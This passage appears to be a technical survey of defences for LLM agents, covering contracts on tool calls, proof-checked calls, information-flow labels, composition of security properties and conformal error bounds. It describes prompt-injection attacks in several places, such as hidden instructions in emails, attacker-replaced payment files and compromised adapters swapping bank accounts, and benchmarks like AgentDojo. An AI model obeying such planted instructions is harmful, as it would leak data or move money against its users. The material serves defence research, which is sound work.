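The joint check takes little computation. The program keeps a count of each rule's missing inputs. When it reaches a new capability, it lowers the count for every rule that needs that capability, and a rule fires when its count reaches zero. For $n$ capabilities and $m$ rules with at most $k$ inputs each, the work grows in proportion to $n + mk$. With 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 three-input rules, that is about 31,000 basic steps. If the full set of capabilities is safe, every smaller set is too, so one run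 covers them all.

If the full set is unsafe, listing every dangerous combination can take far longer. For example, if a forbidden result needs one item from each of 20 pairs, there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, smallest dangerous sets.

Two of the paper's other theorems are wrong, although the main one doesn't depend on them. According to one, it is hard (coNP-complete) to test whether a given set is one of these smallest dangerous sets, but a program only has to compute the closure of the whole set and then the closure of what remains when each element is removed in turn. According to the other, added capabilities bring diminishing returns, but in the three-point example, adding $u_2$ to the empty set gains one point and adding it to $\{u_1\}$ gains two.

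A more practical problem is that the check depends on a complete list of rules. If nobody has written down rule 3, the closure stops at the two separate lists and the program reports that the tools are safe. An unnecessary rule can cause a false alarm, but it won't make the check miss a danger.

Users also know things that aren't in the system. If Payroll listed job titles, anyone who knew who ran the legal department could look up that person's salary without using Directory. The designer can add such knowledge to the starting set, but can never list everything users might know.

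### Can agents spot a dangerous combination?

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether language models can prevent this kind of leak. They wrote 119 scenarios in which several agents each held a different table. In one, separate agents held customers' names, purchases and insurance claims. Together the tables revealed that John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he was probably checking himself for heart trouble.

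An attacking model, Qwen3-32B, questioned the agents one at a time, and each could answer or refuse. The researchers also included harmless questions that required combining tables, so an agent that refused everything would score badly. Each cell below gives the share of private facts the attacker failed to infer, followed by the share of harmless questions that succeeded:

| What the defending agents did | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
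|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned from their own table | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Also had a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
| Also had a history of past questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Also estimated what the questioner knew | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Voted several times alone, any vote could block | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
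| Shared histories and voted, any agent could block | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

In the first row, Qwen and Gemini apparently treated harmful and harmless questions alike. With Qwen, the attacker failed to get 31.1% of the private facts, but 31.1% of the harmless questions failed too. Many of the private facts may therefore have stayed private because of ordinary errors.

The list of sensitive combinations barely helped these two models, probably because it identifies names and purchases as a sensitive pair but doesn't show an agent whether another agent has already given out the names. Asking agents to estimate what the questioner knew blocked far more leaks but also made them refuse more harmless questions.

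Patil and colleagues conclude that sharing histories gives the best balance, which is clearest for Gemini. On the average of the two percentages, voting alone was slightly better for Qwen (78.7% against 78.4%), and GPT-5 did about as well with just a history of its questions. Even the best combination of model and defence both blocked the private fact and allowed the harmless answer in only 61.8% of pairs.

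The attacker had a correct plan of which questions to ask, so the leak rates are close to a worst case for that attacker. The data were synthetic, and Qwen3-32B judged the results. Ordinary code could instead keep a shared log and refuse to release the last piece of any forbidden combination, though the researchers didn't test this. The code would need a complete list of those combinations and a way to recognise one person using two accounts.

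### Contracts over a sequence of tool calls

A contract can also restrict the order of an agent's actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a program that checks each tool call against temporal contracts, whose conditions use words such as "before", "always" and "eventually". In the paper's refund example, the agent must get approval before any refund, and no refund may exceed $42. The contract's assumption might be that the company's policy service supplies valid authorisation data.

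ContrAgent turns the guarantee into a small machine:

```
waiting   + approval            → approved
waiting   + refund              → violated
approved  + refund up to $42    → approved
approved  + refund above $42    → violated
```

If the agent has approval and proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves. It then returns the broken rule to the agent so the agent can try something else. The same machine can also check recorded runs.

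Blocking can't enforce a rule such as "send a confirmation after every refund", because the agent could always send the confirmation later. ContrAgent therefore reminds the agent of unfinished duties at the end of the session, and records a violation if they remain unfinished. Such a rule is like "eventually 1" in the two-variable example, whereas rules that blocking can enforce are like "always 0".

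Several contracts on one agent are easy to combine, since ContrAgent checks every call and can block any that a contract forbids. But the contracts may conflict. For example, if one requires more than seven calls to a tool and another allows at most five, no run can satisfy both. ContrAgent looks for such conflicts before the agent starts and reports the smallest groups of contracts that cause them.

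A temporal contract could prevent the salary leak by forbidding Directory calls after a Payroll call, and vice versa. This works only if the monitor checks both calls as part of the same history. If each session started a new history, a user could query Payroll on Monday and Directory on Tuesday and get both lists.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

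| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedures | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The improvement from 32% to 98% is partly due to a weak baseline agent, which never received the procedures. Compared with putting the procedures in the prompt, ContrAgent mainly helped the agent complete more permitted tasks. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, putting the procedures in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. SOPBench's procedures are explicit conditions and numerical limits, so they are easier to turn into contracts than most company policies.

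ContrAgent can't detect harm that doesn't involve a tool call. The researchers replayed recorded attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. In 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. For example, some attacks only changed the agent's reply.

### Requiring a proof for each call

ContrAgent requires written rules about which calls an agent may make. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead requires the parties to state a condition that must always hold, and the agent to prove that each call preserves it. In the paper's example, a travel agent may commit at most 2,000 euros and may send the client's passport only to the consulate.

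Every tool comes with a model D of the states that a call could lead to, including states partway through the call. Let $v$ be what the agent can see, $s$ a possible current state and $i$ the input to the call. Leaving aside changes while the proof is being checked, the agent has to prove that, for every active state $s$ with $\text{View}(s) = v$ in which C holds,

$$\big(\exists s'.\ D(i,s,s')\big) \;\wedge\; \big(\forall s'.\ D(i,s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')\big)$$

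The second half means that the condition holds in every state the call could lead to. If the agent has committed 1,500 euros and wants to book a 600-euro hotel, no valid proof exists. The first half rules out calls the model doesn't cover. Such a call would have no resulting states to check, so the second half would be true automatically.

A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Suppose a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The agent can't prove that this call satisfies the contract, so the Airlock blocks it without having to detect the attack.

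Ciliberto and colleagues prove that C then holds throughout the contract. They use the same induction as before, since every accepted call preserves C, and so does a control routine that runs between calls. The Airlock runs one operation at a time, so two purchases can't both spend the same remaining budget. The state may change while the Airlock is checking a proof, so the proof must also cover a stated number of control steps.

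This guarantee holds even for a malicious agent if the proof checker is sound, the models cover everything the tools can do, the agent cannot bypass the Airlock, and the control routine starts the contract in a state where C holds. These contracts give a definite answer for each call, unlike contracts that hold only with a stated probability.

### When can two sets of tools share their proofs?

To avoid proving everything again for each new combination of tools, Ciliberto and colleagues group tools into modules, such as one for payments and one for bookings. For each module, they prove coverage, which means that its models include every state its tools can reach, and fidelity, which means that its records remain true of the outside world.

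Their product theorem says that the combined system keeps coverage and fidelity under three conditions:

- The modules describe separate parts of the system and of the world.
- Every combined tool, including the control routine, consists of one tool from each module, though a module may simply wait. The combined model allows a change only if every module's model allows its part.
- Running the tools together causes no effects in a module beyond those its own proofs already cover.

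The third condition is easy to overlook. While the agent books a hotel, the payment provider might charge the account for an earlier purchase. The proofs still combine if the payment module allows for such charges while it waits. They don't combine if the booking tool can also cancel payments and the payment module's proofs don't account for that.

Besides the theorem, the contract needs proofs that it starts correctly, that the control routine preserves C, and that C is strong enough to prevent the harm the parties care about. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked proofs in Lean for one agent under one contract, but haven't yet measured whether agents can find the required proofs quickly enough for practical use.

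The salary case shows why the strength of C needs its own proof. Payroll and Directory could each keep an accurate log of who has received which list. If the two tools don't affect each other, the product theorem guarantees that both logs stay accurate. It doesn't guarantee that salaries stay private. (Even noninterference, the requirement that secret data have no effect on what an outsider can observe, may fail when components that satisfy it are joined.)

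To protect the salaries, C has to mention both logs, for example by requiring that no user appear in both. A user who already has the Payroll list then can't get the Directory list, because the agent can't prove that the call preserves C.

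## How can a constraint on data be enforced along the whole path?

Information-flow control can enforce a constraint along the whole path by attaching a label to each piece of data, combining the labels whenever data are combined, and checking the resulting label before every action. It can stop an internal passage from reaching a contractor even after a model has reworded the passage. It also blocks a lot of legitimate work, so most systems need a trusted component that can make a label less restrictive.

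### Labels for secrecy and trust

A label can record how secret a piece of data is, how trustworthy it is, or both. The simplest secrecy labels are "public" and "internal", and the simplest trust labels are "trusted" and "untrusted". Untrusted data may come from an outsider, so it may contain hidden instructions. A result takes the most restrictive label of its inputs. With ⊔ for combining two labels,

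$$\text{public} \sqcup \text{internal} = \text{internal} \qquad\quad \text{trusted} \sqcup \text{untrusted} = \text{untrusted}$$

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes finer labels. A secrecy label can list the people who may read something. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. A trust label can list the people who may have written something. The summary's trust label lists everyone on either document's trust label, because any of them could have influenced it.

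Their system, FIDES, checks the labels before each tool call. Two of its basic rules are:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if it depends on trusted data alone.
- A message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read the data in it.

The first rule prevents hidden instructions from causing the action. The second limits the damage if a model obeys such an instruction anyway.

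### Following an internal passage to the Sender

Suppose a contractor outside the company asks the policy assistant about a laptop exception. The search finds a public travel policy and an internal pricing rule, and ordinary code carries the labels along:

| Component | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Travel policy; pricing rule | Public; internal |
| Ranker | Both passages, reordered | Public; internal |
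| Writer | A draft based on both | Internal |
| Checker | The same draft with its claims marked | Internal |
| Sender | Nothing, because the recipient may receive only public data | |

In the original design, the Sender could not recognise a draft that contained internal material. Now it can check the draft's label, which depends on what the Writer received and so stays the same even if the Writer rewords the pricing rule or leaves out the citation.

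The check also blocks the draft if the Writer ignored the pricing rule. To give the contractor an answer, the assistant has to remove internal passages before the Writer sees them, and it should do so before ranking. Otherwise an internal passage could push a public one out of the top five, and the answer would depend on internal data even though the Writer never read any.

### Two definitions of "no leak"

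That last effect violates noninterference, a strict definition of secrecy from a 1982 paper by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer. Take two versions of the company's data, $d_1$ and $d_2$, that differ only in their internal parts. Noninterference requires an outsider to see the same thing in both cases:

$$d_1 =_{\text{public}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Run}(d_1) =_{\text{public}} \text{Run}(d_2)$$

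Explicit secrecy is weaker. It takes the steps of one actual run and asks whether those same steps would have produced the same public result with different internal data. If $g$ is the combined effect of the steps, then

$$d_1 =_{\text{public}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\text{public}} g(d_2)$$

Explicit secrecy ignores the possibility that different internal data would have led to different steps. Suppose the assistant reads an internal list of approved suppliers and sends a contractor the stored public message "Please contact finance" only if the contractor is on the list. The text is the same whatever the list contains, so explicit secrecy holds. But a contractor who receives the message can infer that they are on the list, so noninterference fails.

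Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy for FIDES. They argue that noninterference would be too restrictive because it would forbid nearly every call with a publicly visible effect once any tool call might have read secret data.

### FIDES: hiding data from the planner

In an ordinary agent, a single untrusted email in the conversation makes everything after it untrusted. FIDES stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can then call a tool to forward the email without having read it. If the task needs a summary, a second model with no tools reads the email, and FIDES stores the output in another untrusted variable. Because the planning model has seen only trusted data, its decision to send the summary counts as trusted. The summary itself may still be wrong, since hidden text in the email could have influenced the second model.

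The secrecy result covers direct flows of data, but not timing or message size. It assumes that the labels are correct, that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the model is a deterministic function. The last assumption is false for deployed models, as the first section showed.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions from the previous section. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments. The last column is a simple average over those environments:

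| Planner | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 50% |

The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. The zeros also depend on labels that a real team wouldn't have. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would come from. The result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it provides little evidence about how well a team would choose them.

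With checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary planner. The advantage grew to 16 points with OpenAI's o1, which used the variables more reliably. With GPT-4o, FIDES did worse than the ordinary planner in the travel environment (41% against 73%). The rules there allowed many tools to run on untrusted data, so hiding the data brought little benefit. Both models are now old, and newer ones may lose less. Some losses would remain with any model. For example, several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent.

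### Leaks through a branch that never runs

Information can leak through a program's decisions even if every value's label is tracked correctly. Suppose a variable starts as a public "no". If the internal supplier list names the contractor, the program changes the variable to "yes" and labels it internal. Otherwise the variable stays a public "no", and anyone who reads it learns that the contractor isn't on the list. With a second branch of the same kind, the final value can be public in both cases and reveal whether the contractor is on the list.

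*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies this fault in CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes a program for the task before reading any untrusted data. CaMeL's tracker raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs.

Their alternative is the LLMbda calculus, a small formal language for writing agents. Its programs can prompt a model, start a separate conversation and run code that the model has written. Each value has a label, and the interpreter keeps another label for the current point in the program. Inside a branch that depends on the supplier list, this label rises to "internal", and so does the label of everything the branch produces. If the branch tries to add a message to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the run.

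FIDES's secrecy guarantee has no equivalent of this further label, so it doesn't rule out leaks through the choice of steps. Garby and colleagues point out that such leaks can be efficient when data can become code, as in an agent that runs what a model writes.

### What the LLMbda theorem proves

The central theorem is a form of noninterference for programs whose outputs vary. It covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, and the theorem applies to the actual interpreter that calls the model.

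Stopping a run can reveal something about the secret, and the theorem allows for this. Compare two secrets that lead to different chances of each public outcome. In this example, one run in ten stops early with either secret:

| Public outcome | Secret A | Secret B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Approved" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| "Refused" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

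The theorem requires the total in the last column to be at most 1, so this program passes. If secret B gave 0.4 and 0.5 instead, the last column would add up to 1.1 and the program would fail. The difference between the two distributions cannot exceed the average chance of stopping, here 0.1. If no run stops early, the two distributions must be identical.

A leak of this size is usually tolerable once, but it becomes serious if someone can repeat it, because each run can reveal a little more. CaMeL also has this problem because an ordinary Python loop outside its tracker restarts failed runs. In LLMbda, the retry loop is part of the program. Its test agent, Randori, tests its code on artificial data until it works and only then runs it on the real data.

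The theorem doesn't make the labels correct. The tool developer must label each data source properly and put a check before each sensitive action. The model of the world is also simplified, because it treats all data sources as part of the program.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Randori resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. Labels played little part in most of these runs, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the agent's plan would never use. The other 47 combinations accounted for 423 runs, including both failures.

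With GPT-5.2 and no attack, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs. CaMeL completed 32 without its policy checks and 18 with them. But Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can declare untrusted data trusted, so the comparison doesn't show that enforcing noninterference alone prevents so few runs from completing.

### Why labels spread until little is allowed

Under the combining rule, labels can only become more restrictive, an effect called label creep. Once an internal passage enters an agent's memory, everything the agent produces afterwards is labeled internal, and so is everything other agents make from it.

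Data flow is harder to track through a language model than through ordinary code, where a tracker can often show that a result doesn't depend on some input. *GIF* (2026) explains that any token a model reads may slightly affect any token it writes later, so a tracker that tolerates no flow has to be extremely conservative. It proposes measuring how much information passes through a model call and acting only when the amount is large enough. A model's input can also mix text from several sources, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists how to decide which parts should have separate labels as an open challenge.

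The layout of a system affects how far labels spread, because agents in the middle pick up the label of whatever they pass on. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of agents on tasks of 20 tool calls, without running any model, and measured the share of calls that introduced or ran under a sensitive label. With five agents and four sensitive calls, this share was about 5 percentage points higher than in an ideal layout when everything went through a central agent, and about 3 points higher when the agents were arranged in a ring.

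Direct connections avoid this, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. Even the ideal layout couldn't entirely stop labels from spreading, because a call that uses a sensitive result has to carry that result's label.

Labels must also last as long as the data they describe. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If the invoice contains an attacker's bank account and loses its label overnight, Tuesday's payment looks safe. The paper's system stores the label with the saved result. It also has the model write a complete plan before any tool runs, and rejects the plan if any flow in it would break a rule.

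Attacks succeeded in 0.0% of cases on AgentDojo and in 0.2% on a version with several requests in a row. But the checks also reduced the share of completed tasks, from 53.0% to 29.0% on the first benchmark and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the second. Most of the drop came from legitimate tasks in which an important action depends on outside data, such as paying an invoice.

### Lowering a label on purpose

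A declared release is a marked step in the program that lowers a label. Declassification lowers a secrecy label, and endorsement relabels untrusted data as trusted.

In the policy assistant, an internal rule might cap the price of a contractor's laptop. In a release step, code could apply the rule, return one of three fixed answers, "yes", "no" or "ask finance", and label that answer public. One answer reveals at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits, but a contractor who keeps asking about different prices can narrow down the cap. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find one value among 1,024, so the step should also limit the number of questions.

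FIDES supports releases of this kind by adding the type of an output to its label. A policy can accept a yes-or-no value from an untrusted email, because such a value can carry only one bit, and still reject free text from the same email. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their test, so their results don't show how well it works.

LLMbda has an `endorse` command, which a reviewer can search for in the code. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing data can't weaken the protection of secrets. But endorsing data can let a harmful action through, as it did in Randori's two failures. In both, the user asked the agent to pay according to a file, an attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent's plan endorsed them. Without `endorse`, the labels blocked this attack, but with Qwen3.7-plus the agent then completed 30 of 48 ordinary runs instead of 36.

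Some releases require a judgment about meaning, such as whether a proposed message reveals a diagnosis. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system in which ordinary code intercepts every attempt to write or share something and determines whether a release decision is needed. If so, the code calls a separate model that compares the protected records with the proposed output and never sees the conversation.

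Between 0% and 3.3% of protected items leaked across eight kinds of attack. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% with the best of the other defences. The separate model now has to be trusted too, and it still let some items through. The tests covered only people who tried to persuade or mislead the agent, not hidden instructions.

A list of approved release steps can also help a blocked agent continue, as in *APPA* (2026), where the agent looks for a permitted sequence of those steps. APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, with no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. Like the other systems' results, these apply only to the policies tested.

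### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

A release policy describes what an agent may disclose, and someone has to write one for each task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if it leaks only what the reference agent would also leak.

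Suppose an assistant sends its user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting. The user wants this behavior, even though it violates noninterference. Relative security still holds if an attacker's email makes the assistant send the same availability, because an ordinary meeting request would have obtained it. But if the email makes the assistant add a password reset code, relative security fails.

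Dongol proves that one simple defence works for every fixed plan. When the agent first reads untrusted content, it permanently loses every tool that a hidden instruction could call. The proof, checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, assumes that each hidden instruction causes a single tool call and that the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. The attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing.

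This defence would make the policy assistant useless if outsiders could edit any of its documents, because the assistant could no longer send anything once it had read one. Relative security doesn't capture this problem, since the reference agent loses the same tool, so a team has to measure task completion separately.

### When two secure systems leak together

All of these guarantees apply to one system with one set of rules. Two systems that are each secure can leak secrets when connected. *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (McCullough, 1987) extended noninterference to systems whose outputs can vary for the same inputs. The extended version requires that anything an outsider sees be possible with any secret inputs. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examined how connecting systems affects such properties. The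 extended version can hold for each system separately but fail once they are connected.

A small example shows how. Components A and B send each other internal notes, and each chooses at random how many to send. A also receives a secret flag from finance, which counts as one extra item for "yes" and none for "no". At the end of the day, each component publishes whether it handled an odd or even number of items:

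| Flag | Notes from A to B | Notes from B to A | A publishes | B publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 3 | 4 | Odd (7) | Odd (7) |
| Yes | 3 | 4 | Even (8) | Odd (7) |

Someone who sees only A's result can't work out the flag, because A's random number of notes makes either result possible. The same randomness protects B's inputs. But each component receives every note the other sends, so the two counts differ only by the flag. An outsider who sees both results learns that the flag is "yes" whenever the results differ.

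The usual fix is to require a stricter property of each component. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness, and connecting restrictive systems produces a system that is also restrictive. Component A isn't restrictive, because what it publishes changes if a secret item arrives just before the count.

Another option is to restrict the connections. Zakinthinos and Lee later proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition if there is no feedback, meaning that no output returns, directly or indirectly, to the component that produced it. They also gave a method for joining systems with feedback. In the policy assistant, the path from Retriever to Ranker to Writer has no feedback, but a Checker that returns drafts to the Writer introduces it.

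LLMbda avoids the problem for programs written entirely in the language, because joining two of them produces another LLMbda program, which the theorem also covers. The theorem doesn't cover connections to outside systems.

### Continuity: when separate checks add up

Most companies combine security checks from different sources. For example, one component tracks where data came from, another approves actions, and a third translates the approved action into the format a bank expects. In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) ask when such a combination protects the final action.

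In their main example, a gateway approves a payment of 5,000 to "merchant 9", which is an alias for a bank account. An adapter then replaces the alias with an account number. If the adapter is faulty or compromised, it can insert someone else's account and sign the result. The signature is genuine and the payment tool is on the approved list, so checking them would not reveal the change. A permit issued after this step would authorise the wrong payment.

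A rule against changing any field would prevent this, but it would also block every legitimate payment, because the bank needs an account number. Continuity therefore gives each component a contract with four parts:

$$C_i = (A_i,\ G_i,\ P_i,\ M_i)$$

$A_i$ and $G_i$ are the assumption and the guarantee, as in the previous section. $P_i$ lists the fields it must preserve, and $M_i$ lists the changes it may make, each with a test. In the payment example, the adapter must keep the amount and may replace the alias only with the account that a trusted directory has assigned to it. The directory signs a record containing both values, and a separate program compares that record with the change. (The signed requirement lists described earlier protect a fixed list in transit, whereas these signatures also cover permitted changes.)

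Zheng and Yang state seven conditions under which the checks add up:

1. The task starts with an approval from a trusted issuer.
2. Earlier components guarantee everything that later ones assume.
3. Every change to a protected field is a permitted change with valid evidence.
4. No component gives itself more authority or lowers a label without a separate grant or release.
5. The final permit covers exactly the action that the tool carries out.
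6. Just before acting, the tool confirms that the permit is still valid and unused.
7. No other route to the same kind of action avoids this final check.

They prove that if all seven hold, every protected action has a complete and valid chain of approval, even if the planning model is malicious. The proof goes through the handoffs one at a time. It assumes that nobody can forge the signatures and that the trusted issuers, the directory and the checking code behave correctly.

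To test the design, they wrote 32 kinds of fault, such as a changed destination or a reused permit, and placed each in four settings: email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents. With 20 variations of each combination, this gave 2,560 attack instances:

| Configuration | Instances with a harmful effect |
|---|---|
| Gateway policy only | 96.9% |
| Final permit tied to the exact action | 81.3% |
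| Gateway policy and final permit | 65.6% |
| Full Continuity design | 0% |

The combination in the third row failed because nothing connected the action the gateway approved to the action that received the permit. The full design also completed all 700 ordinary tasks and sent all 200 ambiguous ones for further review. It took a median of 7.17 milliseconds per action, excluding network and model time.

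Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, wrote both the design and the faults. They also built the weaker configurations, so these don't represent competing products. The 20 variations change details such as names and amounts but repeat the same fault, so the 65.6% amounts to 84 of 128 distinct cases. A different selection of faults would have produced a different figure.

The paper describes the test as a conformance test, which checks whether the code enforces its own rules against known faults. The test used no language model and doesn't estimate the risk of a real attack. It is more useful for finding which checks matter. When tracking of data sources was turned off, 24 of the 128 cases succeeded again, and the same number did when an action could bypass the final check.

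Even the full design cannot verify that the trusted records are correct. If the directory listed the wrong account for "merchant 9", the payment would pass every check.

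## What is a guarantee worth when components are right only most of the time?

A pipeline's failure rate can be as high as the sum of its components' failure rates. That sum is a reliable upper limit only if each rate was measured on the kind of inputs the component will receive in the pipeline. This condition is hard to meet for components built on language models.

### Contracts with a failure rate

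A probabilistic contract adds a failure rate $e$ to the usual assumption A and guarantee G:

$$\Pr(G \mid A) \ge 1 - e$$

The guarantee fails in at most a fraction $e$ of the runs where the assumption holds. For example, if the policy assistant's Writer has $e = 0.01$, then on average at most one in every 100 drafts it writes from five or fewer current passages contains a claim without a citation.

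A single bad draft no longer shows that the Writer has broken its contract, so a team needs many runs to test it. The team needs about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because a component that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all 300. The contract also has to specify which runs the probability refers to, because the Writer can fail more often on some questions than on others.

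### Adding up the failure rates

Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the events that the first and second components fail. Then

$$\Pr(F_1 \text{ or } F_2) = \Pr(F_1) + \Pr(F_2) - \Pr(F_1 \text{ and } F_2) \le \Pr(F_1) + \Pr(F_2)$$

If each component fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, at most 20 runs contain a failure, and fewer if some contain both. Adding components one at a time gives the union bound:

$$\Pr(\text{any failure}) \le e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n$$

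In a chain of contracts, we only need to count the first failure in each run. When a run goes wrong, some component is the first to break its guarantee. That component's assumption still held, because the earlier components had kept their guarantees. So $e_i$ only has to limit how often component $i$ fails when all the earlier components have worked.

| Components, each right 99% of the time | Any pattern of failures | Independent failures |
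|---|---|---|
| 5 | At least 95% of runs succeed | 95.1% |
| 20 | At least 80% of runs succeed | 81.8% |

Assuming that components fail independently barely improves the result. If the assistant answers 200 questions a day, a 95% guarantee allows an average of ten bad runs a day. Each component in a loop counts once per round, so three rounds between the Writer and the Checker add six failure rates to the total.

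Independence matters much more when one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the Writer makes an error in 10% of drafts and the Checker misses 10% of errors. If the Checker is equally good at catching all the Writer's errors, 1% of drafts get through with an error. But if a team measured that miss rate on another model's errors, and the Checker shares the Writer's blind spots, as many as 10% of drafts could get through with an error.

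### When the sum is misleading

Suppose a team tests the Writer on carefully chosen passages and finds that 1% of its answers are wrong. It tests the Retriever on questions from the people who wrote the policies, and the Retriever misses the right passage 1% of the time. Adding the two rates gives a guarantee of at most 2% wrong answers.

Staff phrase their questions differently, and in real use the Retriever misses 10% of the time. Given the wrong passages, the Writer gives a wrong answer 60% of the time:

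| Passages the Writer receives | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right ones | 900 | 9 (1%) |
| Wrong ones | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 69 (6.9%) |

The real error rate is more than three times the promised limit. The Writer still met its contract, because the contract doesn't cover wrong passages. With the Retriever's real error rate, the sum is 11%, which is a correct limit. Only 9 of the 69 errors in the table came from right passages, so a better Writer would help little unless it handled wrong passages better.

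A rate can also mislead even when every input meets the contract. Suppose the Writer's 1% is an average of 0.5% on questions about employees and 5.5% on questions about contractors, and the contractor questions made up a tenth of the test. If half the questions are later about contractors, the rate rises to 3%, even if the Writer always receives the right passages.

A single score for the whole pipeline can hide which stage changed. Guo (2026) argues in *The Deterministic Horizon* that diagnosing a retrieval pipeline takes at least as many independent measures as the pipeline has stages. In a test on 500 questions, a standard score meant to judge generation changed about as much when retrieval changed as when generation did.

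### Conformal prediction in four steps

Conformal prediction turns a component's scores into a guarantee without assuming that the scores are accurate. For example, it can choose how many passages a Retriever should return so that the right one is included at least 90% of the time:

1. Collect 99 questions for which someone has identified the right passage.
2. Record the score that the Retriever gives to the right passage for each question.
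3. Sort these scores from highest to lowest and take the 90th as the cut-off.
4. For a new question, return every passage that scores at or above the cut-off.

If the new question is like the other 99, its correct passage is equally likely to have any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being in the top 90. In general, for $n$ questions and an allowed failure rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score in place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.

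The condition that the new question is like the others is called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new question in among the old ones would not change the probabilities. The 90% is an average over questions, so the method could work nearly always for employees and much less often for contractors. A poor Retriever still gets the guarantee, but it has to return more passages.

### Combining retrieval and generation

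*TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) divides the allowed failure rate between the two stages of RAG. If the total is 10%, for example, retrieval might get 4% and generation 6%. Retrieval returns a set of passages, and a model answers the question 30 times for each one. The answers are grouped by meaning, and conformal prediction determines how common a meaning must be to be kept. By the union bound, the final set of answers contains a correct one at least 90% of the time. *TRAQ* calibrates the generation stage on correct passages, as the argument about first failures requires.

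The user gets a list of answers. With GPT-3.5, the lists averaged 2.0 to 3.6 different meanings at a 50% target and 5.9 to 12.6 at a 90% target, depending on the dataset. When asked who played in *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland, the system returned five names, which included Garland herself and the correct answer, James Mason.

Average coverage met the targets, but only on questions that Li and colleagues had selected in advance because the right passage was among the first 20 results and a correct answer was among the model's 30 attempts. If a fifth of real questions didn't meet both conditions, coverage under a 90% guarantee could fall to about 72%.

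*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes a method that looks for evidence on both sides of a claim and returns a set of passages for each side. One example is the claim that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on a certain date. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625, which supports the claim, and another gives 40,627, which refutes it. If each set fails at most 5% of the time, both succeed at least 90% of the time by the union bound. In the test, both succeeded 92.1% of the time.

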